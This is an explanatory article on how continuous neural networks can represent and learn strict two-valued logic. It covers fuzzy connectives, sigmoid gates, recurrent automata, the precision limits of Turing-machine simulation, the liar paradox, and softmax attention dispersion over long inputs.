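# Crisp logic in continuous neural networks: representation, learning and paradox

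## Crisp and soft truth values, and how a network computes with them

Classical logic allows a sentence two values, true and false. An artificial neural network is a long formula in real numbers, and training changes those numbers a little at a time until the outputs are close to the desired ones. In a proof, however, every step must be exactly valid. This raises the question of whether a network can carry out strict two-valued reasoning or only approximate it, and whether an approximation is good enough for long chains of reasoning. Some logicians also use values between true and false to treat sentences such as the liar ("this sentence is false"), for which neither classical value works.

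### Two values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* (2010) credits the German logician Gottlob Frege with explicitly introducing truth values into logic in 1891. Frege held that there are exactly two, the True and the False, and treated words like "not" and "and" as functions on them. "Not" turns each value into the other. "And" returns the True when both inputs are the True, and the False otherwise.

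With 1 for true and 0 for false, these operations become Boolean functions, which take zeros and ones and return a zero or a one. A truth table specifies a Boolean function completely by listing its output for every combination of inputs. Two inputs give four rows, each with output 0 or 1, so there are sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs. With n inputs the table has 2ⁿ rows, which is more than a million at n = 20. "Not", "and" and "or" are enough to build any Boolean function. Each row with output 1 gets an "and" that is true only in that row, and "or" joins the results. Operations that build a sentence's value from the values of its parts are called connectives, and values that are exactly 0 or 1 are called crisp.

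### Degrees of truth

"Petr is young" fits this scheme badly, since Petr may be young to some extent. Fuzzy logic gives such a sentence a degree of truth, a number from 0 (totally false) to 1 (totally true). Jan Łukasiewicz and Alfred Tarski published a logic of this type in 1930, but the name comes from Lotfi Zadeh's 1965 theory of fuzzy sets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, the mainstream version keeps the classical principle that the truth values of a sentence's parts determine the truth value of the whole sentence.

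That still leaves open how "and" should combine 0.7 and 0.8. Logicians usually require that the order and grouping of the parts make no difference, that raising one part's degree of truth never lowers that of the whole, and that joining a sentence to a fully true one leaves its degree unchanged. Many functions meet these conditions, but every continuous one is pieced together from three basic functions, which is why the same three families keep appearing.

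| Family | x and y | x or y | if x then y | Ten claims of degree 0.95, joined by "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min/max (Gödel) | min(x, y) | max(x, y) | 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y | 0.95 |
| Product | x · y | x + y − x · y | 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y/x | about 0.60 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | min(1, x + y) | min(1, 1 − x + y) | 0.50 |

Neural network researchers generally use 1 − x for "not x" in all three families, but logicians do so only for Łukasiewicz logic. The other two families have their own "not x", which is 1 when x is 0 and 0 otherwise.

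For crisp inputs, every "and" in the table returns 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, as in Frege. The rows differ only when inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the last column shows by how much for ten claims that each have a truth value of 0.95. Min returns the lowest value however many claims there are, so the result is still 0.95. The product shrinks by a factor of 0.95 with each claim, and 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. The Łukasiewicz "and" adds up the shortfalls and subtracts the total from 1, so ten shortfalls of 0.05 give 0.50.

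Suppose the ten claims are all true, but 0.95 is as close to 1 as the network gets, and its users round the final answer, counting anything above 0.5 as true. With the Łukasiewicz "and", the answer is right for up to nine claims, exactly 0.5 at ten, and wrong from eleven on. With the product it is wrong from fourteen on, and with min it is always right. Whether a small error per claim makes the final answer wrong therefore depends on the connective and the number of claims.

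The same arithmetic applies to chains of deduction. Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013), in *Fuzzy logic and probability*, state that in Łukasiewicz logic, if A is true to at least degree r and "if A, then B" is true to at least degree s, then B is true to at least degree max(0, r + s − 1). If we start from a fully true fact and apply rules of degree 0.95 one after another, each application lowers the guaranteed degree by 0.05, so it reaches zero after twenty. The conclusion may still be true, but the proof no longer guarantees any degree of truth.

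None of the families keeps all the classical laws. For a sentence x of degree 0.5, Łukasiewicz logic gives "x and not x" the value 0 and "x or not x" the value 1, as in classical logic, but it also gives "x and x" the value 0 instead of 0.5. With min, "x and x" equals x, but "x and not x" has value 0.5. *An Introduction to Fuzzy & Annotated Semantic Web Languages* (Straccia, 2018) lists as a known result that min is the only function meeting the usual conditions for "and" under which "x and x" always equals x. Keeping that law, with 1 − x for "not", therefore means accepting that some contradictions are half true.

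### A degree of truth is not a probability

Probabilities and degrees of truth are both numbers from 0 to 1, and people often confuse them. Straccia uses rain to distinguish them. "It will rain tomorrow" will turn out either true or false, and a probability of 0.6 measures how unsure someone is about which. "This is heavy rain" can be partly true. Suppose its degree of truth is 0 up to 5 mm an hour, then rises linearly to 1 at 7.5 mm and stays there. At 6.5 mm an hour, the sentence is true to degree 0.6, even if someone has measured the rain and has no doubt about the amount.

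The two also combine differently. If the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.5, the probability of no rain is also 0.5. "It will rain and it will not" then has probability 0, but "it will rain and it will rain" has probability 0.5. Every part of both sentences has probability 0.5, so no table of connectives can compute the probability of an "and" from the probabilities of its parts. Hájek and colleagues regard this as the main difference between the two notions.

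The ten claims from the table are another example. If each has probability 0.95, the probability that all ten hold can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95, depending on how the claims are related, and is about 0.60 if they are independent. These are the three numbers in the table's last column. Each fuzzy "and" assumes a fixed relationship between the claims, whereas calculating the probability requires knowing how they are actually related.

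A neural network's output of 0.9 could be a degree of truth or a probability. *Logic Tensor Networks*, a framework for training networks under logical constraints, treats such outputs as degrees of truth, while another system, DeepProbLog, treats them as probabilities. According to *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), degrees take less computation. One pass through a formula gives its degree, whereas finding its exact probability requires adding up the probabilities of the situations in which it holds, and there can be 2ⁿ situations for n basic claims.

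### Neurons and gradient descent

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, the bias, and applies an activation function f to the sum:

output = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A network connects many of these neurons, using the outputs of some as inputs to others. The activation function closest to logic is the step function, which returns 1 for a positive sum and 0 otherwise. With weights 1 and 1 and bias −1.5, a step neuron computes "and" exactly, since the sum is 0.5 when both inputs are 1 and negative for the other three combinations of 0 and 1.

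The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the sum, is a smooth version of the step. With the same weights and bias, it gives 0.62 where the answer should be 1, and 0.38 in the two nearest rows where it should be 0. Multiplying the weights and bias by twenty changes these outputs to 0.99995 and 0.00005, but no multiplier makes them exactly 1 and 0. Another common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

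Nobody sets the weights of a large network by hand. Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance against its slope:

new w = old w − η · (slope of the loss with respect to w)

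Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number. The program then recomputes the slopes and repeats, often millions of times. For a weight deep inside the network, the chain rule of calculus gives the slope as a product of factors along the path from that weight to the output, or a sum of such products if there are several paths. Each neuron on a path contributes the slope of its activation function as one factor.

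The step function fails here because its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it has no slope. One zero factor makes the whole product zero. For example, a step neuron with a single input of 1, a weight of 0.3 and a bias of −0.5 computes a sum of −0.2 and outputs 0 when the desired output is 1. Raising the weight to 0.4 leaves both the output and the loss unchanged. Any weight above 0.5 would give the correct output, but gradient descent leaves the weight at 0.3 because the slope is zero. With a sigmoid instead of the step, raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 moves the output from 0.45 to 0.48. This reduces the squared error, so gradient descent raises the weight.

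Smooth functions make a network easier to train but its truth values less crisp, and crisper values make it harder to train. The slope of the sigmoid is at most 0.25, at a sum of zero. At a sum of 10 or −10, where the output is crisp for most purposes, the slope is about 0.00005. A neuron inside the network whose output is crisp but wrong is therefore slow to correct. Soft connectives can also have flat regions. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) note in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* that the slopes of the Łukasiewicz "and" are zero on as much as half of its domain.

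### Attention, softmax and temperature

The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, has one more component that bears on logic. To apply a rule, a reasoner has to find the right fact among many. A transformer does its looking-up by attention. For each position in the text it computes a score for every position it may draw on, turns the scores into weights and takes a weighted average of what those positions hold. The softmax function does the conversion:

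weight of position i = e^(sᵢ/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + … + e^(sₙ/T))

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores and T is the temperature. The weights are positive and sum to 1. At temperature 1, three positions with scores 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 10 the weights are nearly equal, and at 0.1 the top position's weight is 0.99995. If the top position holds the value 1 and the others hold 0, the look-up returns 0.67 at temperature 1, which is a blend of the right fact with two irrelevant ones. Training can sharpen the choice without changing T, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the temperature.

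Hard attention puts all the weight on the highest score, or shares it among the highest scores if they tie. It returns exactly the right fact, but it shares the step function's defect of having zero slope, here with respect to the scores, because a slight change in them normally doesn't change which is highest.

### A sentence with no crisp value

Greater precision would, at least in principle, bring all of these approximations closer to the classical answer, but some sentences have no classical answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) gives the standard example, a sentence L that reads "L is false". If L is true, its claim holds, so L is false. If L is false, its claim again holds, so L is true. If every sentence is either true or false, L is therefore both. In classical logic, a contradiction like this implies every sentence.

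L needs a truth value v such that v = 1 − v. Neither of the two crisp values, 0 and 1, satisfies this equation, but 1/2 does. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* states the general classical position that no formula can be equivalent to its own negation.

Calling L neither true nor false avoids the contradiction for L, but not for a slightly different sentence, U, which reads "U is not true". If U is neither true nor false, then it is not true. That is what U states, so U is true after all. The same problem arises without direct self-reference if Max's only claim is "Agnes's claim is true" and Agnes's only claim is "Max's claim is not true".

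The argument relies on one principle about the word "true", namely that "S is true" holds exactly when S does. Most proposed solutions restrict that principle or change the logic around it. Larger weights and lower temperatures would not help a network that had to give L a crisp value satisfying v = 1 − v, because no such value exists.

### Three questions that people run together

"Neural networks can do logic" may mean at least three things, and people often cite evidence for one as proof of another. A ten-input "and" is enough to distinguish them.

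Whether some setting of the weights computes a given function is a question about representation, and we can answer it mathematically without training a network. For example, a step neuron with ten weights of 1 and a bias of −9.5 computes the AND of ten binary inputs.

Whether training finds such a setting depends on the activation function, the starting weights, the examples and the loss. The step neuron just described works perfectly, but gradient descent could not have produced it, because every slope along the way is zero. We can therefore infer little about what training will do from a proof that good weights exist. Nor does a failed training run show that good weights don't exist.

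Length generalisation means staying correct on inputs or proofs longer than any in training. The ten-input neuron fails if it is given an eleventh input, also with weight 1, and its bias is unchanged. When ten inputs are true and one is false, the sum is 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 and the neuron returns 1, which is wrong. No test with ten inputs could have exposed this fault, because the neuron was correct on all 1,024 rows of the ten-input table. Length generalisation is the hardest of the three to establish by experiment, because there is always a longer problem that nobody has tried.

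## Proofs that continuous neurons can carry out Boolean logic

Sigmoids, ReLUs and softmax are continuous, and so is any network that combines them. If such a network accepts every input in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ and outputs only 0 or 1, its output must be constant, which appears to rule out two-valued logic. To see why, suppose the output is 0 at some point a and 1 at some point b. As the input moves along the straight line from a to b, the output changes continuously from 0 to 1, so it must equal 1/2 somewhere on the way, which contradicts the assumption that it is always 0 or 1. More generally, a continuous function that takes only the values 0 and 1 on a connected domain, meaning one that is all in one piece, is constant.

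The argument is correct, but logic does not require such a function. A truth table sets the output only at the 2ⁿ corners of the cube, where every input is 0 or 1. Because the corners are separate points, a continuous function can take any values on them. For example, the product x · y is continuous and agrees with "and" at all four corners of the square. It takes every value between 0 and 1 elsewhere on the square, but crisp inputs are always at the corners.

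The outputs at the corners don't have to be exactly 0 and 1 either. A threshold at the end can count everything above 0.5 as true, and the argument does not apply to the threshold because it is a step. The network then needs only a margin between its output and 0.5. Some inputs inside the cube must still give exactly 0.5, and near them a tiny change flips the final answer. This is harmless for crisp inputs, but it matters inside a deep network, where each layer receives soft outputs from the previous layer.

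### Gates from threshold neurons

The oldest proofs use binary rather than continuous neurons. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, modelled a nerve cell that either fires or does not at each time step. It fires if enough excitatory inputs and no inhibitory inputs are active. For nets without loops, they proved that a formula of propositional logic describes when each neuron fires, and that a net exists for every formula of a certain class. They built these nets from four parts: a delay, "or", "and", and "and not".

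Their worked example models an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin briefly, but only cold if it stays longer. In their net, the "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two. The "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps.

A net in which nothing fires without input can only compute formulas that are false when all their parts are false, which excludes a plain "not". The bias of a modern neuron removes this restriction because it acts like an input that is always on. The step neuron for "and" described earlier computes "or" if we raise its bias from −1.5 to −0.5. A step neuron with a single weight of −1 and a bias of 0.5 computes "not".

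No single step neuron can compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of x and y is true. To output 0 at (0, 0), the neuron needs b ≤ 0. To output 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), it needs w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding the last two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0, so the neuron also outputs 1 at (1, 1), where the answer should be 0. *Building Logic from Neurons*, a course chapter, computes XOR with five neurons: two for "not", two for "and" and one for "or".

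Two ReLU neurons are enough:

XOR(x, y) = relu(x + y) − 2 · relu(x + y − 1)

The formula gives 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 2 − 2 = 0 at (1, 1). These values are exact, with small weights and no step. Between these points, the function also takes values between 0 and 1, as the connectedness argument requires. For instance, it gives 0.5 at (0.5, 0).

### Any truth table, and what it costs

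Step neurons can also build any Boolean function from its truth table, row by row. Each true row needs only one neuron. That neuron's weight is 1 for each input that is 1 in the row and −1 for each input that is 0, and its bias is 0.5 minus the number of ones.

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, give a proof for continuous neurons. Their activation function, here called the clipped line and written clip(z), returns 0 when z is below 0, z when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1. Every Boolean function can be written as a polynomial in its inputs. For example, XOR is x + y − 2xy, and "if x then y" is 1 − x + xy. One clipped-line neuron computes the product of m crisp inputs exactly, as clip(x₁ + … + xₘ − m + 1). A weighted sum of such neurons can therefore compute any Boolean function.

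Both constructions can produce very large networks. *Building Logic from Neurons* gives an upper limit of n + 2ⁿ + 1 neurons for the row-by-row network, which is over a billion for 30 inputs. Many functions can be computed by much smaller networks. With 20 inputs, parity, which is true when an odd number of inputs are true, is true in 524,288 rows of the truth table, but a chain of 19 XOR gates computes it with 38 ReLUs. Finding the smallest network for a given function is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

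Continuous neurons do not reduce these requirements by much, at least in shallow networks. In *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets*, Maass (1997) considered constant-depth networks with arbitrary real weights and piecewise polynomial activation functions. When the inputs and outputs are Boolean, step neurons with weights of only −1, 0 and 1 can simulate such a network with only somewhat more size and depth.

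### How steep neurons remove error

The ReLU formula for XOR is exact when its inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but it can amplify small errors. Suppose we compute the parity of 64 false inputs with a tree of these gates six levels deep, and each input is 0.01 instead of 0. The error doubles at every level, so the final output is 0.64, which rounds to true instead of false.

A steep sigmoid behaves differently. Consider the "and" gate

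output = sigmoid(k(x + y − 1.5))

where k sets the steepness, and suppose each input is within 0.1 of its crisp value. The hardest true case is x = y = 0.9, where the sum in the brackets is 0.3. The output there is at least 0.9 if 0.3k ≥ ln 9, that is, if k is at least about 7.33. The hardest false case is x = 1 and y = 0.1, where the sum is −0.4, and a k of 5.5 is enough. With k = 7.4, then, inputs within 0.1 of crisp always give an output within 0.1 of crisp. The next gate receives inputs that are as good as the first gate's, so we can stack the gates to any depth without the error growing.

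A chain of gates shows how sharp the boundary is. Each gate receives the previous output on both of its inputs, starting from x = 1. Since "x and x" should equal x, the value should stay at 1.

| Gate | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

At k = 4, a true sentence has become false by the third gate. At k = 8, the value settles near 0.972 and stays there however long the chain is. This value is a stable fixed point, meaning that the gate maps it to itself and moves nearby values towards it. A stable fixed point near 1 exists only when k is above about 7.2.

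Increasing the steepness k cannot correct every input error. At k = 8, a starting value below about 0.867 drifts to 0 instead of 0.972. If both inputs are 0.75, their sum is 1.5 and the output is 0.5 for every k.

Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, prove the general result for any loop-free circuit of step neurons. They replace each step with a function that levels off at two limits, as the sigmoid does, and multiply all weights and thresholds by one large factor. The new network has the same number of neurons, and its output is as close as we like to the circuit's with a probability as close to 1 as we like, even if random noise disturbs every neuron's sum. They first choose a size R that the noise rarely exceeds, and then a factor large enough to keep each sum far out on the flat part of the curve even after the noise has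 moved it by R.

### Automata in recurrent networks

A loop-free circuit has a fixed number of inputs, but a proof or a text can be of any length. A recurrent network feeds its neurons' outputs back in at the next step, so it can process an input of any length, symbol by symbol, with the same weights. Its counterpart in the theory of computation is the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol. An automaton with two states can tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The sets of strings that finite automata can recognise are called regular languages. The set of all strings that begin with 0 is regular, but the set of strings with some zeros followed by equally many ones is not, because the machine would have to count arbitrarily many zeros.

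To act as an automaton, a network has to store its state for as long as the input lasts. A single neuron can store one bit by feeding its output s back to itself:

next s = sigmoid(k(s − 0.5))

For k above 4, this has two stable fixed points, one on each side of 0.5. At k = 8 they are about 0.02 and 0.98, and the neuron settles at whichever is nearer to its starting value. At k = 3, a neuron that starts at 1 goes through 0.82, 0.72 and 0.66 towards 0.5, so it loses the bit.

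The automaton's transition table is a Boolean function of the current state and symbol, so the gates already described can compute it. If the gates are steep enough, the states stay nearly crisp after any number of symbols, so the network is correct on strings of every length. Omlin and Giles published constructions of automata in recurrent networks in 1996. The stability argument in *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy of Second Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) also relies on the sigmoid having two stable fixed points.

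### Turing machines and the precision they need

A Turing machine is a finite automaton with an unlimited tape, and it can compute anything a computer can. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a finite network of clipped-line neurons with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, taking about four steps for each step of the machine. They estimated that 1,058 neurons are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

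The number of neurons is fixed, so the unlimited tape has to go into the digits of the neurons' values. Siegelmann and Sontag split the tape at the reading position into two stacks of bits, and store each stack as one number q in base 4. The digit 1 stands for the bit 0, the digit 3 stands for the bit 1, and q = 0 is an empty stack. Four simple operations are then enough:

- Adding a bit b on top: new q = q/4 + (2b + 1)/4
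- Reading the top bit: clip(4q − 2)
- Removing the top bit t: new q = 4q − 2t − 1
- Testing for an empty stack: clip(4q), which is 0 if the stack is empty and 1 otherwise

A stack with 1 on top of 0 has the code 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. Reading the top digit gives clip(1.25) = 1, and removing it leaves 0.25, the code for a single 0.

Base 4 matters because of the connectedness argument. In ordinary binary, a number starting 0.1000 and a number starting 0.0111 can be as close together as we like, so no continuous function can return 1 for the first kind and 0 for the second. In base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3, stacks with 0 on top lie between 1/4 and 1/2 and stacks with 1 on top lie between 3/4 and 1, so the clipped line can rise from 0 to 1 in the gap between them.

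However, the gaps between deeper digits get progressively smaller. Each stored bit takes two binary digits of the neuron's value, so a standard 32-bit floating-point number, which has 24 significant binary digits, holds a stack of about twelve bits. Removing a bit also multiplies any error in q by four, and a steep neuron cannot remove that error without erasing the lower digits too. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that storing whole tapes in single neurons soon runs into hardware limits. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) says the result unrealistically assumes arbitrary precision and unlimited computing time between input symbols.

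With fixed precision, the network is a finite automaton again. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) notes that a network whose state consists of D numbers of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) different states. For a thousand 16-bit numbers, that limit is 2^16,000, so the automaton can be far too large for anyone to write down.

Published claims that recurrent networks are as powerful as Turing machines, and that they are only finite automata, are therefore both correct. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, trace the conflict to the arithmetic that each proof assumes. They argue that rounding is not a small error we can ignore, because it changes the laws of arithmetic that the proofs use. In 32-bit floating point, for example, (1 + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ is 0, but 1 + (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) is 1. They also show that diagonal state-space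 models with nonnegative multipliers, a family of recurrent networks, cannot count modulo an even number in floating point but can count modulo any even number, which includes parity, with unsigned integers.

### What noise takes away

Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, studied what a recurrent network can compute if random noise moves its state a little at every step. Under a mild smoothness condition on the noise, the network can recognise only regular languages, however weak the noise, even with unlimited time and arbitrary real weights. The simulation of Turing machines fails because noise of any size makes all digits of the state beyond some point unreliable.

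Maass and Orponen proved that for every regular language, and so for every finite automaton, there is a bound on the size of the noise below which some recurrent network recognizes the language without error. The bit-storing neuron shows why this is possible, because at k = 8 a stored 1 never falls below 0.83, even if noise lowers the neuron's value by 0.1 at every step.

Maass and Sontag proved that Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size, is far more damaging than bounded noise. No recurrent network with Gaussian noise can recognise even the strings that begin with 0 at a fixed reliability above chance. In their proof, the noise has some probability c at every step of sending the network to a state that doesn't depend on the previous one, which erases everything stored so far. The chance that no erasure has happened after r steps is at most (1 − c)ʳ, so the first symbol's influence on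 the answer tends to 0 as the string gets longer. These networks can therefore recognise only languages in which the last few symbols determine whether a string belongs, apart from a finite number of exceptions.

The result applies only when a single network must work on strings of unlimited length, and even then c can be extremely small if the weights are large. For strings up to a given length, we can unroll the network into a loop-free circuit with one copy per step, then make it as reliable as we like by scaling up the weights. Digital computers have small, bounded rounding error and no Gaussian noise in their arithmetic, so they are closer to the case in which networks can still implement automata.

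### What it means to encode a theory

Each network so far computes a given function. It is less obvious what it means for a network to contain a logical theory, which is a set of sentences. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, start from a small example with three sentences, "C if A", "C if B", and "A". Their network has one step neuron each for A, B and C, and a hidden neuron h that receives A and B and feeds C. If the network starts in the wrong state, with only B and C on, then A and h are on after one update, and A, h and C are on after two. The state then stays the same, with A and C true and B false. A and C are exactly the facts that follow from the three sentences by forward chaining, which means applying every rule whose conditions are already proved until nothing new appears.

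In their general definition, a mapping assigns to each state of the network one or more interpretations, which are ways of making the basic sentences true or false. We then collect the interpretations of the states that the network approaches in the long run. If there is at least one, and the theory is true in all of them, the network is a "neural model" of the theory. It is also a "semantic encoding" if the sentences true in all of these interpretations are exactly those that follow from the theory.

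A network can be a neural model of a theory without encoding it. Take the theory "A or B", and a network that always settles with A true and B false. The network never violates the theory, so it is a neural model. But it does not encode the theory, because A is true in every state it settles in and A does not follow from "A or B". The same issue arises in the three-sentence example, where the final state makes B false, but in classical logic the three sentences do not determine whether B is true. The network encodes them only under the convention of logic programming, where anything we cannot derive counts as false.

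The mapping also needs some restrictions. Suppose a network merely copies its input, and we map each copied problem to its correct solution. The definition alone would count this network as encoding the solutions, even though they come entirely from the mapping. Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore want the mapping to be natural instead of arbitrary. They leave the exact conditions to the context, but suggest that a small change in the network's state should change the interpretation only slightly. With crisp truth values, this can hold across a connected set of states only if the interpretation is constant, for the reason given at the start. It can also hold within separate regions around the stable states, and steep neurons create such regions.

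### What existence proofs leave open

All these proofs start from weights that someone has chosen. McCulloch and Pitts even assumed that the structure of the net does not change with time. Researchers have since set the weights of much larger networks by hand, including a version of the language model BERT that does forward chaining, but neither the proofs nor these networks show whether training would find such weights.

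The property that keeps a long chain of reasoning accurate is also likely to make its early steps hard to train. A gate reduces error because its slope at the stable value is less than 1. In the chain with k = 8, the slope at 0.972 is about 0.43, so each gate cuts a small error by more than half. Gradient descent multiplies the same slopes together as it works backward through the chain, so after ten gates the gradient has shrunk by a factor of about 4,000. Steeper gates shrink it much more.

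Training with noise can also produce the kind of stability that the proofs put in by hand. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added a little noise to the activation function while training recurrent networks. Training compensated for the noise by pushing the neurons to the flat ends of their range. The networks' states formed separate clusters, and each symbol led reliably from one cluster to another. When the researchers disturbed a state at random, the network returned to the original clusters.

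Even so, a trained network may not contain the automaton we would have built. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on regular languages and looked for a simple function that maps the network's state to the state of the smallest automaton. They found one only for a coarser machine, in which small groups of the automaton's states are merged into "superstates".

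## Proofs about attention: when soft selection can imitate a hard choice

The gates in the earlier proofs receive their inputs along fixed connections, but a transformer receives facts and rules as text, in any order. To apply "if the valve is open, the tank fills", it must use attention to look up whether the valve is open and ignore every other fact.

Softmax gives every position a positive weight, so with two or more positions it can never put all the weight on one. But if the right position holds the value 1 and all the others hold 0, a threshold at 0.5 still gives the correct answer as long as the right position has more than half the weight. It is difficult to keep that much weight on it as the text gets longer.

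### Why attention spreads out

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that softmax must lose its sharpness if the scores stay within fixed limits. Suppose n scores lie between m and M, let d = M − m be their spread, and let t be the temperature. The numerator of any weight is at most e^(M/t), and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least e^(m/t), so

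weight of any item ≤ e^(M/t) / (n · e^(m/t)) = e^(d/t) / n

The same argument with m and M exchanged shows that every weight is at least e^(−d/t)/n. As n grows with d and t fixed, all the weights therefore shrink in proportion to 1/n. Veličković and colleagues call this dispersion.

They also measured the spread in two of Google's open language models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, on a computer program of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The spread averaged 5.69 across Gemma 2B's attention heads. At temperature 1, e^5.69 is about 296, so no item can hold half the weight once there are more than about 592 items. This bound is loose, because even in the best case, with one score at the top and all the others at the bottom, the top weight falls to a half at 297 items and to about 7% at 4,000.

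However, some heads have much wider spreads. The largest spread in Gemma 2B is 14.78, and at that spread the bound rules out a weight of one half only beyond about 5.2 million items. The largest in Gemma 7B is 32.74, which raises the threshold to about 330 trillion items, far more than any text contains. The lemma therefore doesn't show that every head fails at practical lengths.

A theorem in the same paper shows that a standard transformer with a finite vocabulary can't avoid dispersion by producing larger scores for longer texts. The model starts from finitely many token vectors, which all lie in some closed, bounded region. Feedforward layers are continuous, so they map a closed, bounded region to another one. Attention takes weighted averages, which stay within the range of the vectors being averaged. After any fixed number of layers, the vectors and their scores therefore lie within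 limits that don't depend on the length of the text.

Dispersion then forces errors. Suppose a single-head network must name the largest token in a list, and the list has one *a* followed by many copies of a smaller token *b*. Once the weight on *a* is too small for the computer's number format to register, the network gives the same output as it would for a list of only *b*s, so it must get one of the two lists wrong.

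### The margin has to grow like log n

The positive result uses nearly the same arithmetic. Suppose the right item's score beats every other score by at least a margin g. Each of the n − 1 rivals then has at most e^(−g/t) times the right item's weight, so

right item's weight ≥ 1 / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−g/t))

The top-scoring item is guaranteed 99% of the weight only if g/t is at least ln(99(n − 1)). That is about 7.3 for 16 items and 14.3 for 16,384, so a list about a thousand times as long needs g/t to be only about twice as large. If g/t stays at 7.3, the guaranteed weight falls to about 8% at 16,384 items.

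Veličković and colleagues tested this kind of selection with a small network with one attention head. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten class labels, and the network had to give the label of the item with the highest priority. They trained it on sets of 5 to 16 items, tested it on larger sets, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

| Items | g/t needed for 99% of the weight | Weight guaranteed by g/t = 7.3 | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy with adaptive temperature |
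|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 | 99% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 8.7 | 96% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 256 | 10.1 | 85% | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 11.5 | 59% | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 12.9 | 27% | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 14.3 | 8% | 12.4% | 14.0% |

Guessing would score 10%, so at 16,384 items the network did little better than chance. The accuracies fall about as fast as the weights calculated for a fixed margin, but the agreement is partly luck, since the margin in this task also shrinks as the number of items grows. The two highest of n random priorities differ by 1/(n + 1) on average, about 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384.

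The last column shows results for adaptive temperature, a partial remedy that needs no retraining. The method measures how spread out the attention weights are, lowers the temperature according to a fitted curve, and applies softmax again. The gains are small but statistically significant from 64 items upwards. When Veličković and colleagues used the method while fine-tuning Gemma 2B on thirty textbook algorithms, accuracy improved on nearly all of them. They still call it an ad hoc fix and say their theorem applies to it.

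Setting the temperature to zero can fail in large sets, because the wrong item may have the highest score and would then get all the weight. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, found that softmax networks trained on this task score priorities with errors of a few thousandths of the range. Errors this small hardly matter with 16 items. With 16,384, about fifty items lie in the top 0.003 of the range, so the errors can put them in the wrong order, and changing the temperature cannot correct it.

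Another of Mohsenvand's networks had accurate scores but read them too softly. It compared priorities directly, but training used a soft count of the comparisons, and accuracy fell to 42% at 4,096 items. Reading the same weights at zero temperature, the idea behind Mohsenvand's "cold attention", gave at least 99.96% accuracy at every size. Poor accuracy on long inputs can therefore come from dispersion, inaccurate scores, or both.

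### Lowering the temperature as the input grows

If the margin g is constant, we can multiply every score by c · ln n before applying softmax. The rivals' combined weight is then at most (n − 1) · n^(−cg/t) times the right item's weight. This factor tends to zero as n grows if cg/t is greater than 1.

Mohsenvand tested the logarithmic rule on the card game SET, with weights set by hand so that only the temperature could cause errors. Three cards form a set if, for each attribute, they are all the same or all different. The network had to decide whether two cards on the table completed a set with a card in hand. Errors appeared from 48 cards on when the temperature was tuned for 8 cards, and from 256 on when it was tuned for 32. When the inverse temperature grew with the logarithm of the number of candidates, every answer was correct up to 364 cards, the largest number tested.

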